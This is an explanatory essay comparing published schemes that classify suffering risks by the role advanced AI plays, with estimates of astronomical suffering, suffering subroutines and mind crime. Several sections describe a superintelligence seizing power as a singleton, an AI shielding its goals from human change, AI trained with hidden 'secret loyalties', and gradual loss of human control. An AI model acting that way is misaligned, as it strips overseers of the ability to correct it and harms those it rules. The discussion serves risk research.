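# Classifying suffering risks by the role advanced AI plays in them

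## What a suffering risk is, and the terms used to describe AI's part in it

A suffering risk, or s-risk, is the possibility of a future that contains far more severe suffering than Earth has seen in its history. The idea comes from a small group of researchers who work between moral philosophy and AI safety, and most of them give advanced AI a large role in such futures. They differ over whether an AI might cause the suffering while pursuing a goal nobody intended, cause it on the orders of a cruel owner, or prevent it. Several authors therefore sort suffering risks by what AI does in them. These schemes use a definition of suffering risk, some very large numbers, and the terms superintelligence, singleton, alignment and principal.

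### The definition

*Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) defines a suffering risk as one whose adverse outcome would cause "severe suffering on an astronomical scale", vastly more than all the suffering on Earth so far. The definition requires both severity and scale.

To rank severity, Sotala and Gloor borrow a grid from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who classifies bad events by how many people they affect and how badly. A stolen car is personal and endurable, a death is personal and terminal, and human extinction is global and terminal. Bostrom's grid also has a "hellish" column beyond "terminal", though he put no concrete outcome in it. Sotala and Gloor add torture followed by death for one person and a "global hellscape" for a civilisation. As evidence that some conditions are worse than death, they cite a survey of severely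 ill hospital patients, a majority of whom rated being unable to get out of bed, or living on a feeding tube, as worse than death. They concede that the patients were judging these conditions in advance, but add that some people in countries with legal euthanasia have chosen death over such a life.

They distinguish three outcomes by the amount of suffering. In an astronomical suffering outcome, some fraction of the population at some time suffers hellishly, and the population is so large that this fraction's suffering outweighs all the suffering in Earth's history. In a net suffering outcome, more people at some time lead mostly unhappy lives than mostly happy ones. In a pan-generational net suffering outcome, the unhappy outnumber the happy among everyone who will ever live. The difference matters to moral theories that add up happiness and suffering. A classical utilitarian might accept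 an astronomical suffering outcome if it came with a much larger number of happy lives, but would always reject a pan-generational one. So a suffering risk need not be worse than extinction, and whether a given one is worse depends partly on the moral theory.

DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* uses an older definition by David Althaus and Gloor, in which s-risks are events that cause suffering "in cosmically significant amounts", judged relative to the size of the long-term future. If a civilisation spread over millions of galaxies had a thousand times as much suffering as Earth's whole past, all of it in one planetary system, it would easily meet the 2017 definition but arguably not the older one. Today's worst large-scale practices meet neither. Baumann (2018) notes in *A typology of s-risks* that even animal agriculture does not count, because the suffering would have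 to exceed the present amount by several orders of magnitude.

### How large "astronomical" is

Sotala and Gloor use earlier estimates that the energy output of one star could support up to 10^25 minds and that humanity might eventually settle tens of millions of galaxies. The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10^26 watts, or about 38 watts for each of 10^25 minds. That is roughly twice what a human brain uses but well below what a human body uses at rest, so the estimate only makes sense for minds that run on computers. Philosophers disagree about whether such minds could suffer.

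For the number of galaxies, they cite *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013), which gives a higher count. Armstrong and Sandberg describe a project to dismantle the planet Mercury, build a swarm of solar collectors from the material and use the power to launch self-copying probes at every galaxy within reach. Because the universe is expanding, the number within reach depends on the speed of the probes: 116 million galaxies at half the speed of light, 762 million at 80 per cent and 4.13 billion at 99 per cent. With very light probes, the launches would take about six hours of the Sun's output. The paper explores what known physics allows and does not forecast that anyone will do this.

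A short calculation shows why a small unhappy fraction is enough. It counts suffering in units of one being suffering for one year, and deliberately overestimates past suffering. DiGiovanni puts the number of land animals killed for meat at about 70 billion a year by 2020. The other inputs are round assumptions chosen to be too high, except the figure for wild animals, which is stipulated.

| Past suffering, on generous assumptions | Years of suffering | Share of one star's 10^25 minds that would match it in a year |
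|---|---|---|
| All humans who have ever lived (about 10^11), each miserable for 100 years | 10^13 | one in a trillion |
| Farmed land animals, 70 billion a year for 1,000 years, each miserable for a year | 7 × 10^13 | about one in 140 billion |
| 10^15 wild animals alive at any moment for 500 million years, always miserable | 5 × 10^23 | one in twenty |

Counting wild animals greatly raises the total to be matched. Without them, misery among a tiny fraction of the minds around a single star would be enough, but with them, a substantial minority of those minds would have to be miserable, or more stars would be needed. On these assumptions, ten million galaxies, each with as many stars as the Milky Way (2.5 × 10^11), would hold 2.5 × 10^43 minds. If one in 50 billion billion of them were miserable, their suffering would match the bottom row in a year.

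Doubts about computer minds weaken the argument but don't defeat it. If eight billion ordinary people lived around each of those stars and one in a million were in agony, there would be 2 × 10^22 sufferers at a time. Their suffering would exceed the human total almost at once and the wild-animal total in about 25 years. The definition does require either artificial minds in enormous numbers or life spread far beyond Earth. Anyone who thinks both are impossible has no reason to worry about suffering risks in this sense.

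### Superintelligence and singleton

A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than humans at nearly every task, including planning and inventing technology. AI is directly linked to scale, since Armstrong and Sandberg's project already assumes machines that mine, build and launch without human labour. DiGiovanni gives further reasons to expect AI to matter here: people can copy software but not workers, computers don't have the limits of a biological brain, and an AI may pursue one goal very consistently.

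Bostrom uses the term "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which no rival can oppose. A singleton could exist without AI, for example as a world government or a world in which everyone had come to hold the same values and goals. Sotala and Gloor think neither is likely to happen soon and consider a superintelligence the most likely candidate. But a superintelligence would not necessarily become a singleton, because several might exist and compete.

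The concept of a singleton matters because many bad outcomes come from competition. Nearly everyone might agree that the world would be better if every country halved its military and spent the savings on infrastructure, yet no country has an incentive to go first. A singleton could make that change. It could also do something monstrous, and nobody could stop it. This is why Sotala and Gloor treat superintelligence as both a possible cause of suffering risks and a possible cure.

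DiGiovanni also argues that such an arrangement might last. An agent judges every plan by its current goals, so a plan that lets someone rewrite those goals will usually score badly. A capable AI would thus tend to protect its goals from change. If the first AI able to defeat its competitors could also shield its goals from human interference, the world might enter a state that lasts for a very long time, which is usually called lock-in.

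### Aligned with whom?

An AI's principal is the person or group whose aims it is meant to serve, such as a user, a company, a government or, at least in aspiration, humanity. An aligned AI pursues what its principals intend, while a misaligned AI pursues goals that its makers did not intend. An AI can be aligned even if its principals' aims are bad.

For example, 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises people on careers with social impact, warns in *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025) of "secret loyalties", in which AI systems seem to serve the public but their developers have trained them to advance the interests of hidden controllers. Citizens who discovered this would say that the AI had betrayed them, but in the terms defined above it is aligned, since it does what its real principals intend. Better methods for making AI follow its principals' wishes would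 make the scheme work better.

Sotala and Gloor use "aligned" less narrowly, writing of aligning AI with human values. They expect an aligned superintelligence to try to set up a singleton that prevents suffering outcomes, because such outcomes go against most people's values. That inference assumes the principal is humanity, and it fails if the principal is a dictator. Even if the principal is humanity, the inference is shaky, because Sotala and Gloor also list an AI that cares only about humans, or about sufficiently human-like minds, as one route to mass suffering among other minds.

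DiGiovanni concludes that aligning AI with human intent looks neither sufficient nor necessary for preventing suffering risks from AI, because the intent may be cruel or careless, and because an AI could depart from its makers' intentions and still have no reason to create suffering minds. A goal that merely avoids creating mass suffering seems to Sotala and Gloor much easier to specify than one that captures all of human value, which may require getting a very large number of details right.

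### Sorting by mechanism, and sorting by AI's role

The most widely used scheme sorts suffering risks by how the suffering arises. In Baumann's version, incidental s-risks are by-products of the efficient pursuit of profit, knowledge or entertainment, as in factory farming. Agential s-risks come from intent to cause harm, through sadism, hatred, revenge or threats made in a conflict. Natural s-risks arise without a powerful agent, as when wild animals suffer on many planets. If humans carried wildlife to other planets while making them habitable, the animals' suffering would instead count as incidental. Baumann presents this as one classification among others, and also separates known from unknown risks, and risks to humans from risks to animals or artificial minds.

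Suppose that vast numbers of artificial workers suffer because suffering makes them productive. In Baumann's scheme this suffering is a by-product, and no further detail is needed to classify it. Classifying it by AI's role requires knowing how the workers came to be built. If a misaligned AI built them for a purpose of its own, the remedy lies in how developers give an AI its goals. If an obedient AI built them for a company that did not care, the AI is working as intended, and the remedy has to come from law, public values or limits on what owners may order. The published schemes that sort by AI's role are meant to separate such cases, and Baumann's can be used to check whether they overlook dangers in which AI has no part.

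Such a classification is meant to show which remedy fits which danger. For each type of risk, Baumann asks how much suffering to expect from it, what makes it more likely, what would reduce it, and whether some measures work against several types at once. He also warns that a vivid scenario seems more typical than it is, and that all the scenarios described so far may account for only a small fraction of the total risk.

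### How likely, and how many people work on it

Sotala and Gloor claim that suffering risks are comparable to extinction risks in both severity and probability. But in its problem profile *‘S-risks’*, 80,000 Hours guesses that outcomes worse than extinction are very unlikely, much less likely than extinction itself.

The two positions are less opposed than they look. The profile's low guess covers only futures worse than extinction. It is far less dismissive of suffering that merely exceeds everything in Earth's past, which is the 2017 definition, and says that a large future population leading varied lives could well contain that much. DiGiovanni writes for the Center on Long-Term Risk, which aims to reduce suffering risks, and wants more work on the problem, but even DiGiovanni thinks the worst of these risks are much less likely than extinction. Neither Sotala and Gloor nor the profile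 gives a numerical probability. Sotala and Gloor mainly describe ways a disaster could happen, which is a reason to take the risk seriously but does little to show that it is as likely as extinction.

The main reason for optimism is that people want the future to go well and hardly anyone wants it to go badly. Sotala and Gloor reply that people often don't use the means they have to do good, citing an estimate of 795 million people suffering from hunger while a third of all food goes to waste. The profile likewise cites factory farming and slavery as precedents.

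80,000 Hours estimated in its September 2022 profile that fewer than 50 people worldwide worked explicitly on reducing suffering risks. It does not seem to have replaced the profile, as its archive, which runs to September 2026, lists no other problem profile on the subject. When it revised its ranking of problems in June 2025, it kept suffering risks among its "emerging priorities", a group of more speculative issues that could become critical as AI develops.

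The count of 50 is thus four years old, but the two organisations the profile names as central to the field are still small. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) records the departure of two leaders within the year and plans for three to five new posts in 2026. Center for Reducing Suffering's *CRS Fundraiser 2025* (2025) sets a goal of $200,000, enough for three full-time-equivalent staff. By comparison, 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)* puts the number of people working on AI alignment and control at about 1,000. Some of them do relevant work but are not counted among the 50. The Center on Long-Term Risk helped to discover that a language model trained on narrow examples of bad behaviour can become malicious in general. The Center considers this failure especially worrying for suffering risks, and OpenAI and Anthropic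 have since followed up on the finding.

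## Three published ways of sorting suffering risks by AI's role

Three published schemes, from 2016, 2017 and 2026, sort suffering risks by what AI does in them. They share several terms, including "controlled" and "aligned", but each uses a different criterion, so the same future can fall under headings that look unrelated.

### Did the AI's goals come out as its makers intended?

In *Suffering-focused AI safety*, Gloor (2016) assumes that one superintelligence gets far enough ahead of its competitors to shape the future alone. He sorts the bad outcomes by how the superintelligence's goals came about, into "controlled AI gone bad", "near misses" and "uncontrolled AI".

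Controlled AI gone bad covers cases in which the superintelligence has exactly the goals its builders wanted, and those goals are bad. The builders might want to punish an outgroup, as religious fundamentalists might want to punish sinners. In other cases, they don't want anyone to suffer, but their goals allow it. They might care only about humans, so the AI ignores suffering in animals or in its own worker programs. They might tell the AI to maximise happiness without regard for people who hold other values, so it may accept a good deal of suffering if avoiding it would mean giving up too many happy lives. Or they might give everyone alive a planet or galaxy with no rules about what happens there, and some of the new owners enjoy hurting others.

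In a near miss, the builders know the dangers and try to get things right, but make a mistake. Gloor's plainest example is an AI whose goal includes a description of human-like beings and conditions meant to be good for them. An error in the description makes the conditions terrible, and the AI tries to fill as much of the universe as possible with these beings. He also includes AIs that care about sentient minds in the right way but reason from a bad foundation, such as mistaken starting probabilities or a faulty decision rule.

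An uncontrolled AI has goals that its creators never intended, or goals that they did intend but not for an AI that would take over the world. For example, Gloor would call a program uncontrolled AI if a laboratory gave it the goal the laboratory wanted for a test, and the program then became far more capable than anyone expected. Unless the AI's design imitates the brain, he expects its goals to have nothing to do with sentient beings, so any suffering would arise in the things it builds or runs while pursuing them.

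The border between near misses and uncontrolled AI is unclear because Gloor describes near misses by both the care their builders take and the result, a "nearly-controlled AI". A careful team might still build an AI whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi, and a reckless team might get close to good values by luck. How close the AI's goals are to good values seems the better test, because an AI whose goals don't involve people has no direct reason to fill galaxies with them.

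Gloor proposes different remedies for each type. For controlled AI, he suggests spreading concern for animals and unfamiliar kinds of minds, encouraging people with different values to cooperate, and supporting the AI project with the best values. For near misses, he wants safety researchers to solve the worst problems first, so that later progress doesn't produce AIs that are almost right. For uncontrolled AI, he suggests finding out which designs would cause the most suffering if they failed and concentrating safety work on them. He also proposes fail-safe measures, design features that keep suffering low if an attempt to align an AI fails. These are easiest to introduce where near misses are the danger, because builders who already worry about the risks will be open to them, whereas uncontrolled AI is more likely to come from people who aren't worried.

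### Does a superintelligence cause the suffering, or could it prevent it?

Sotala and Gloor's 2017 scheme divides outcomes mainly by whether a superintelligence could prevent them or cause them, regardless of what its builders intended. The preventable group contains disasters that can happen when nobody is in overall charge, such as competition that makes everyone miserable and new technology that makes cruelty easier. The other group has three headings. Suffering subroutines are worker programs or subagents that can suffer. Mind crime is harm to sentient minds that exist only inside an AI's computations. Flawed realization, a term from Bostrom, means that the AI's goals match human values in most respects but contain a flaw that drastically changes the result.

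Gloor's earlier types still appear, one level down. The "pathways" under suffering subroutines and mind crime include an AI that cares only about humans (formerly a kind of controlled AI gone bad) and an AI that is indifferent to suffering because alignment failed (formerly uncontrolled AI). Flawed realization is close to the old near miss. Extortion, in which an AI creates suffering minds to put pressure on an opponent who cares about them, is new. The AI built to punish sinners no longer has its own entry, but punishment appears in the preventable group, where a civilisation keeps criminals alive indefinitely to torture them.

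The two groups overlap, because a superintelligence that ruled as a singleton could prevent almost anything, including harm that another superintelligence would otherwise cause. In the paper's classification, private cruelty can fall into either group. If people torture sentient characters in a computer game, the suffering belongs to the preventable group. If an AI follows its makers' instructions to give each person a galaxy, and the owners torture simulated people there, the suffering belongs to the group that AI causes, because the AI rules and allows the torture.

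By that standard, a ruling AI should also count as causing suffering that it merely allows. Suppose its makers told it never to interfere with nature, and animals suffer on a million planets. The AI has done nothing to them, but nobody else could help. Sotala and Gloor have no heading for this case. Whether someone groups it with the outcomes that AI causes will depend on whether they think failing to help is as bad as harming.

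Whether an outcome counts as astronomical, net or pan-generational net depends on the suffering it contains, not on AI's role. Suppose a civilisation has 10^25 minds, the number that one star might support. If one in ten is in agony and the rest are happy, this is an astronomical suffering outcome, since within six months the suffering of those 10^24 minds would exceed even the generous estimate for all past wild animals. But it isn't a net one, because the happy outnumber the unhappy nine to one. If six in ten were instead mildly but persistently unhappy, it would be a net suffering outcome, though arguably not an astronomical one, since nobody's suffering would be hellish. Only the astronomical grade requires the scale that makes something a suffering risk. The definition of a net suffering outcome sets no minimum size, so a world of ten people could meet it.

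Sotala and Gloor think that suffering subroutines and mind crime could each lead to any of the three grades. But they discuss one argument, from the researcher Carl Shulman, that connects the grade to AI's role. He imagines civilisations that spend part of their resources on computers designed to produce as much pleasure or suffering as possible per unit of energy. What these computers produce could outweigh everything else. Even a slight bias towards kindness would then leave more happiness than suffering, provided that both take the same energy to produce. If Shulman is right, net suffering outcomes are unlikely unless a singleton without compassion stops anyone from creating this happiness. But the same technology makes astronomical suffering outcomes more likely, because someone could use it to extort people who care about suffering.

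### Who is in charge?

Leighton and Veldran (2026) present the newest scheme in *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance*. They divide 21 scenarios into human misuse of AI, uncontrolled misaligned AI, and uncontrolled AI aligned with flawed values. They write mainly for policymakers and AI developers. Leighton directs the Organisation for the Prevention of Intense Suffering. They posted their abstract and a table of the scenarios on the Effective Altruism Forum on 14 July 2026.

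Human misuse covers repressive governments, autonomous weapons and small groups with bioweapons. It also covers companies that automate jobs, sell addictive products or use AI to make factory farming more efficient. "Misuse" is used broadly here, since most of these companies want profit and are indifferent to the harm.

Uncontrolled misaligned AI might exploit humans as resources, hurt them to make them obey, retaliate against them or gradually take power from them. Two entries concern death more than suffering. In one, an AI kills humans because they are in its way, and in the other, an AI eliminates all sentient life out of supposed benevolence.

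Leighton and Veldran put most weight on uncontrolled AI aligned with flawed values. Such an AI might lock in present practices, expand factory farming, spread wild animals to new places or create new lives full of chronic pain. They warn of AI "preserving and amplifying our present moral blind spots", and say that discussions of AI safety have overlooked the whole category. This criticism seems fair for AI governance but not for research on suffering risks, since Gloor had already described, ten years earlier, an AI that cares only about humans.

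Many entries in the table also don't meet Sotala and Gloor's definition of a suffering risk. Unemployment and addictive products can hurt hundreds of millions of people without causing nearly as much suffering as has already occurred on Earth. Leighton and Veldran's scheme covers "large-scale intense suffering", a much lower bar than astronomical suffering, so it includes both present harms and possible future suffering across galaxies. This makes it more useful to a regulator, but anyone using it to rank suffering risks would first have to remove many entries.

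### The two meanings of "controlled"

Suppose a team builds a superintelligence, gives it exactly the goals they wanted and lets it run the world from then on. Nobody on the team thought about wild animals. The AI turns thousands of planets into nature parks for human visitors, and the animals there live short and painful lives. Gloor would classify this as controlled AI gone bad, while Leighton and Veldran would classify it as uncontrolled AI aligned with flawed values, even though they agree on the facts.

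Gloor calls an AI controlled if its builders succeeded in shaping its goals, whether or not anyone could later overrule it. Leighton and Veldran use "control" to mean that humans hold power over the AI now, whatever its goals are. The claim in one work that controlled AI is dangerous therefore doesn't conflict with the claim in the other that governments should ensure human control.

Two separate facts are involved, whether the AI's goals are the intended ones and whether humans can still overrule it, and they can combine in four ways:

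- If the goals are as intended and humans hold power, a bad result is controlled AI gone bad for Gloor (provided the AI is a superintelligence) and human misuse for Leighton and Veldran.
- If the goals are as intended and the AI holds power, the result is the nature-park case.
- If the goals are not as intended and the AI holds power, Gloor has near misses and uncontrolled AI, while Leighton and Veldran have uncontrolled misaligned AI.
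- If the goals are not as intended but humans can still overrule the AI, Gloor's near misses and uncontrolled AI still apply (again provided the AI is a superintelligence), but Leighton and Veldran have no class for it.

This gap in the 2026 scheme probably matters little for suffering on an astronomical scale, because people could stop the AI if they noticed what it was doing and cared. But people could also lose power to AI gradually, which Leighton and Veldran include among their scenarios of misaligned AI. For much of the process, it would be hard to tell who was in charge.

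### Three scenarios

The following cases are invented to test the schemes.

In the *prison worlds* scenario, a regime rules many star systems with the help of AI no smarter than its officials. On the regime's orders, the AI finds and sentences dissidents, and machines torture them and keep them alive.

In the *botched utopia* scenario, a careful team wants a superintelligence to fill the galaxy with flourishing people, but measures flourishing by what people report about their lives. The AI creates enormous numbers of beings who are always in pain but always report that they are content.

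*Competing firms.* Thousands of companies around many stars use artificial minds as workers. Anxious minds work harder than happy ones, so a company that uses happy minds goes bankrupt. Most owners would welcome a ban on creating anxious minds, but no authority is strong enough to enforce one.

| | Three types (2016) | Cause or prevention (2017) | Who is in charge (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting question | Did the goals come out as intended? | Does a superintelligence cause the suffering, or could it prevent it? | Do humans hold power, and if not, what are the AI's values? |
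| Classes | Controlled AI gone bad; near misses; uncontrolled AI | Preventable outcomes; caused outcomes (suffering subroutines, mind crime, flawed realization) | Human misuse; uncontrolled misaligned AI; uncontrolled AI aligned with flawed values |
| Meaning of "controlled" | The builders shaped the goals as they wished | Plays no part in the classes | Humans hold power over the AI |
| Prison worlds | **Gap**: no superintelligence | Preventable (technology that enables cruelty) | Human misuse |
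| Botched utopia | Near miss | Caused (flawed realization) | **Gap**: falls between the two uncontrolled classes |
| Competing firms | **Gap**: no single AI decides | Preventable (bad incentives) | Human misuse, though no company can stop it alone |

Gloor's classification doesn't cover the prison worlds because all its types involve a superintelligence, and in these worlds AI is only a tool. How much this matters depends on how long tyrants have useful AI before superintelligence arrives. If that period is short, a regime with weaker AI won't have time to spread across many stars, and the worst it could do would fall far short of a suffering risk. The gap is more serious if obedient, moderately capable AI remains the best available for centuries, or if the people who control it get to decide the first superintelligence's goals.

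The botched utopia has no row in Leighton and Veldran's 2026 table. The AI is misaligned, because it pursues something the team that built it did not intend. But the table lists the most similar scenarios, an AI that optimises some measure other than suffering and an AI that replicates lives full of pain, under flawed values, and this team's values were fine. Leighton and Veldran mainly recommend that policymakers give more weight to preventing suffering, which would not have helped a team that already did. Better methods for specifying goals or a fail-safe measure might have helped. Gloor thinks that near misses may involve more suffering than uncontrolled AI does, so in his view the missing class could be the worst of all.

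Only Sotala and Gloor's classification of the competing firms suggests a remedy. Leighton and Veldran would probably call the firms' conduct misuse, since their examples of misuse include companies that create suffering in AI systems as a by-product. But persuading one company to stop would bankrupt it while the others carried on. The owners need an enforceable agreement, and a singleton is the extreme case of this.

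### Misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks

Writers on general AI risk, who mostly have other catastrophes in mind, divide risks in their own ways. An older division has only two categories, accident and misuse. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* describes accident risks as those from AI systems that behave in unintended ways, and misuse risks as those from people who use AI for malicious purposes. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected in *Thinking About Risks From AI* that some dangers fit neither category. For example, AI might make nuclear deterrence less stable even if it worked as designed and nobody used it maliciously.

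Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) sorts the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, into four categories. In misuse, a user instructs the AI to cause harm. In misalignment, the AI does something that it knows its developer did not intend, according to PM Global's summary, *Google DeepMinds Responsible Path to AGI*. In a mistake, the AI causes harm without realising it. Structural risks come from conflicting incentives among several parties, such as countries, companies and perhaps AI systems, according to Fortune (2025).

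The plan groups together risks that similar measures could reduce, and it concentrates on misuse and misalignment. It treats mistakes as much less likely to cause severe harm, because testing and other ordinary safety engineering work well when there is no adversary. It describes structural risks as a much bigger category, in which each risk often needs its own remedy.

Under DeepMind's condition about what the AI knows, some near misses count as misalignment and others as mistakes. The superintelligence in the botched utopia would surely understand that its makers didn't want people to be in constant pain, so its behaviour counts as misalignment. An AI with a mistaken theory of which minds can suffer might cause just as much pain without realising it, which would count as a mistake. DeepMind's optimism about mistakes may not extend to this case, because testing helps when engineers can watch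 a system fail, repair it and try again, and they may get no second attempt with a superintelligence that has already taken control.

The biggest gap in the suffering schemes is structural risk. Sotala and Gloor include much of it among their preventable outcomes, but Gloor's 2016 types and the 2026 table have no class for it, although both mention conflict. Other work on suffering does cover these dangers. *The case for suffering-focused AI governance* lists harmful institutions, more intense conflict and concentrated power, alongside misuse, as ways AI could increase suffering.

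DeepMind's four categories also leave out an AI that faithfully carries out careless values. In the nature-park case, no user wants to cause harm, so it isn't misuse. The AI does what its developers intended, so it isn't misalignment. It may know that the animals suffer, so it isn't a mistake, and there is no clash between several parties. This gap supports Leighton and Veldran's complaint that AI governance overlooks such cases. The categories also cover only harm that AI contributes to, not suffering that AI could prevent.

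Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, reviews many such divisions and concludes that the choice of categories seems fairly subjective. He prefers to describe each risk along seven dimensions, including whether the harm is intentional, whether it comes from humans, AI or both, and whether one agent or several are involved. These three distinguish the three scenarios, since the prison worlds are intentional, the botched utopia is an unintended result of one AI's actions, and the competing firms involve many agents. But none of these dimensions records how close an AI's goals are to the intended ones, so a botched utopia and an AI whose only goal is to calculate pi would get the same description, although Gloor expects very different amounts of suffering from them.

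General schemes also measure severity differently from Sotala and Gloor's. *Risk Decomposition*, from a textbook by the French AI safety centre CeSIA, separates the cause of a risk from its severity, as Sotala and Gloor do. The worst level on one of its scales is "crushing", which covers both death and a permanent, drastic fall in quality of life. This scale would give human extinction and a world of endless torture the same rating, whereas Sotala and Gloor would put endless torture a step higher, in their "hellish" column.

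Reducing the risk in one class can increase it in another. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current techniques for aligning AI plausibly make catastrophic misuse more likely. They think alignment methods without this side effect are possible in principle, and they recommend robustness and AI control methods and especially good governance. In Gloor's terms, successful alignment makes uncontrolled AI less likely but creates more opportunity for controlled AI gone bad, and partly successful alignment may lead to a near miss. Whether alignment reduces expected suffering depends on how much suffering each class would involve, including how much an AI would cause if its goals had nothing to do with anyone's welfare.

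## Misaligned AI that causes suffering as a by-product

Suppose a superintelligence wants only to calculate as many digits of pi as it can. It has no reason to hurt anyone, and no reason to avoid hurting anyone either. An AI with nearly correct goals, or one that turned malicious after narrow training, might aim at people directly. Gloor expects the pi calculator to cause suffering only through the things it builds and runs along the way. His argument has four steps:

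1. A powerful AI with almost any goal has a reason to gather resources, because matter, energy and computers help with nearly everything.
2. To gather and use these resources, the AI builds workers and runs simulations.
3. Some of the workers and simulated beings can suffer.
4. Nothing in the AI's goals counts against their suffering, so it creates them whenever doing so helps even slightly.

If a misaligned AI spreads across galaxies, using even a small share of its resources in ways that cause suffering as a by-product would be enough to make the suffering astronomical.

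An AI with a modest-sounding goal might still gather resources. Gloor, following Bostrom, thinks that a far-sighted AI that cared only about keeping its own reward signal at the maximum would want to settle other galaxies even after seizing control of the signal, to protect itself, keep its options open and do research.

Sotala and Gloor suggest that a singleton's indifference may last because it has no rivals or partners whose goodwill it needs, and so may face no equivalent of the conditions under which humans evolved empathy. Its workers might therefore suffer far more than the members of an advanced human civilisation, who would have an interest in helping each other.

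An indifferent AI could also avoid causing suffering by accident. If workers that can suffer use slightly more resources than workers that can't, the AI will build the ones that can't. The amount of suffering therefore depends on whether the most efficient minds for the job can suffer, which nobody knows. DiGiovanni thinks mass suffering of this kind is unlikely by default if people can very easily design digital workers that suffer little or not at all. That seems right for a civilisation that cares a little about suffering, because a little effort would be enough. A completely indifferent AI won't make even that effort, so it would choose the painless design only if that design also used the fewest resources.

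### Suffering subroutines

In programming, a subroutine is a set of instructions that performs one task, such as calculating the area of a circle. Brian Tomasik uses the word much more broadly in Reducing Suffering's *What are suffering subroutines*, to mean almost any part of a larger system that takes in information, processes it and acts on the result. A football player is a subroutine of a team in this sense, but the typical cases are parts too simple to advocate for themselves. A suffering subroutine is a subroutine that suffers.

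The term covers very different things. Gloor mostly has in mind "robot workers" and "robot scientists", which would invent technology and organise the AI's expansion into space. These might be capable agents with plans and goals, though perhaps very unlike human workers. The term also covers ordinary software.

Tomasik shows how hard it is to say whether simple software is well or badly off, even assuming it has any welfare. He considers a program that finds the shortest route through a network. It might be happy because it nearly always succeeds, or unhappy because it spends almost all of its running time without having found the route. Programs that learn from rewards are also hard to judge. One could treat positive rewards as pleasure and negative ones as pain, but a programmer may be able to add the same amount to every reward without changing what the program does. For example, adding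 ten to rewards of +5 and −8 makes them +15 and +2, which removes the apparent pain but leaves the behaviour the same.

If very simple subroutines can suffer, misaligned AI may not be the main problem. Tomasik points out that a simulated paradise could contain a great deal of hidden suffering, for example in parts of the inhabitants' minds that they aren't aware of. Human brains have many sophisticated parts, so simulating happy people might even create more suffering subroutines than running paperclip factories. On this view, the total amount of computing in the future may predict suffering better than how humane the civilisation is. Tomasik is undecided about how much simple subroutines matter, and he feels little concern for present-day software.

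The AI's indifference makes a clearer difference for more capable workers, because a compassionate AI could look for designs that don't suffer. The number of workers could be very large. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the computing power available around one star could support 10^25 minds, and an AI used a millionth of it to run 10^19 workers. If one worker in a hundred were always miserable, their suffering would pass the generous estimate for all of human history within an hour. It would pass the estimate for wild animals in about five million years, or in about 5,000 years if the AI ran as many workers around each of a thousand such stars.

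### Mind crime

*Mindcrime*, an entry in Arbital's online guide to AI alignment, describes three ways that mind crime, a term from Bostrom, could happen. An AI might model humans in so much detail that the models are people, model whole civilisations in the same way, or build subsystems that are themselves people. Sotala and Gloor would class the subsystems as suffering subroutines and use "mind crime" mainly for simulations.

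For example, Arbital describes an AI that wants to predict the behaviour of a man named Fred. If Fred is unhappy, or might be, the AI may consider thousands or millions of hypotheses about him and run each as a model. A model could be a person of some kind without being Fred, or even human. The unhappy models might really suffer, and the AI would delete each one once new evidence ruled it out, which Arbital compares to murder.

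A calculation with invented numbers suggests that predicting living people would not be enough for a suffering risk. Suppose an AI simulates a million versions of each of eight billion people, each for one simulated day, and every version is miserable. The total is about 2 × 10^13 years of suffering, roughly twice the generous estimate for all humans who have ever lived but more than 20 billion times smaller than the estimate for wild animals. The AI would have to run vastly more of these simulations, or simulate something much bigger.

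Simulating evolution could cause suffering on a very large scale. Gloor suggests that a superintelligence might run many such simulations on planet-sized computers to find out how common aliens are and what they are likely to value. Sotala and Gloor add that the AI might want to locate the "Great Filter", the obstacle that would explain why humans see no other civilisations. A complete simulation of the history of life on Earth, detailed enough for every animal to feel what the original felt, would contain as much suffering as that history did. An AI with the resources of a galaxy might run far more than a hundred of them.

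An AI may not need this much detail, though. Epidemiologists can predict how a disease will spread without modelling how any patient feels, and an AI could perhaps learn how often intelligence evolves by simulating populations instead of nervous systems. DiGiovanni thinks that civilisations would have a strong incentive to run detailed simulations for more accurate forecasts, and that they might leave the suffering in to preserve accuracy or save effort. The accuracy argument seems stronger, because leaving out the animals' inner lives would usually save effort too. The danger is thus greatest if the AI can't get the answers it needs with less computation.

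### Do useful minds have to suffer?

The main evidence that useful minds might suffer is that evolution produced so many that do. Sotala and Gloor cite a US National Research Council committee's conclusion that at least all vertebrates should be regarded as able to feel pain. Pain seems to have evolved because it guides behaviour, for instance by teaching an animal to avoid fire. Sotala and Gloor infer that pain might be the simplest way to guide behaviour, in which case an AI might use it too. Gloor had earlier written, more cautiously, that evolution's record "weakly suggests" that some of the easiest ways to build a mind also give it the capacity to suffer.

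Sotala and Gloor also give a reason why the workers might have bad experiences without good ones. They draw on the psychologist Barbara Fredrickson's theory that negative emotions prompt specific responses, such as fleeing or attacking, while positive emotions encourage play and exploration, which help people build skills and friendships. An AI that met all its workers' needs and wanted to stay in control of them might have little use for workers with friends and interests of their own, so it could give them fear without joy.

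Evolution is a poor guide to what a good designer would do, however. It can only modify existing animals a little at a time, and it works with nerve cells, whereas a superintelligence could start from scratch. Pain might also be unnecessary for motivation. Sotala and Gloor mention David Pearce's idea of minds that run on "gradients of bliss", which always feel good but feel better when things go well. A designer that cared about welfare would have reason to choose such minds, but an indifferent AI would not unless they needed fewer resources or worked better.

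The philosopher Thomas Metzinger sets requirements for suffering that many useful programs might not meet. Metzinger (2016), in *Suffering*, describes four conditions and holds that a being cannot suffer if it fails any of them:

- The being is conscious.
- It has a conscious model of itself, so it experiences its states as its own.
- This self-model includes states with negative value, which the being wants to end.
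- The being can't distance itself from these states, because it experiences them as simply real and doesn't notice that its own mind is representing them. Metzinger calls this property transparency.

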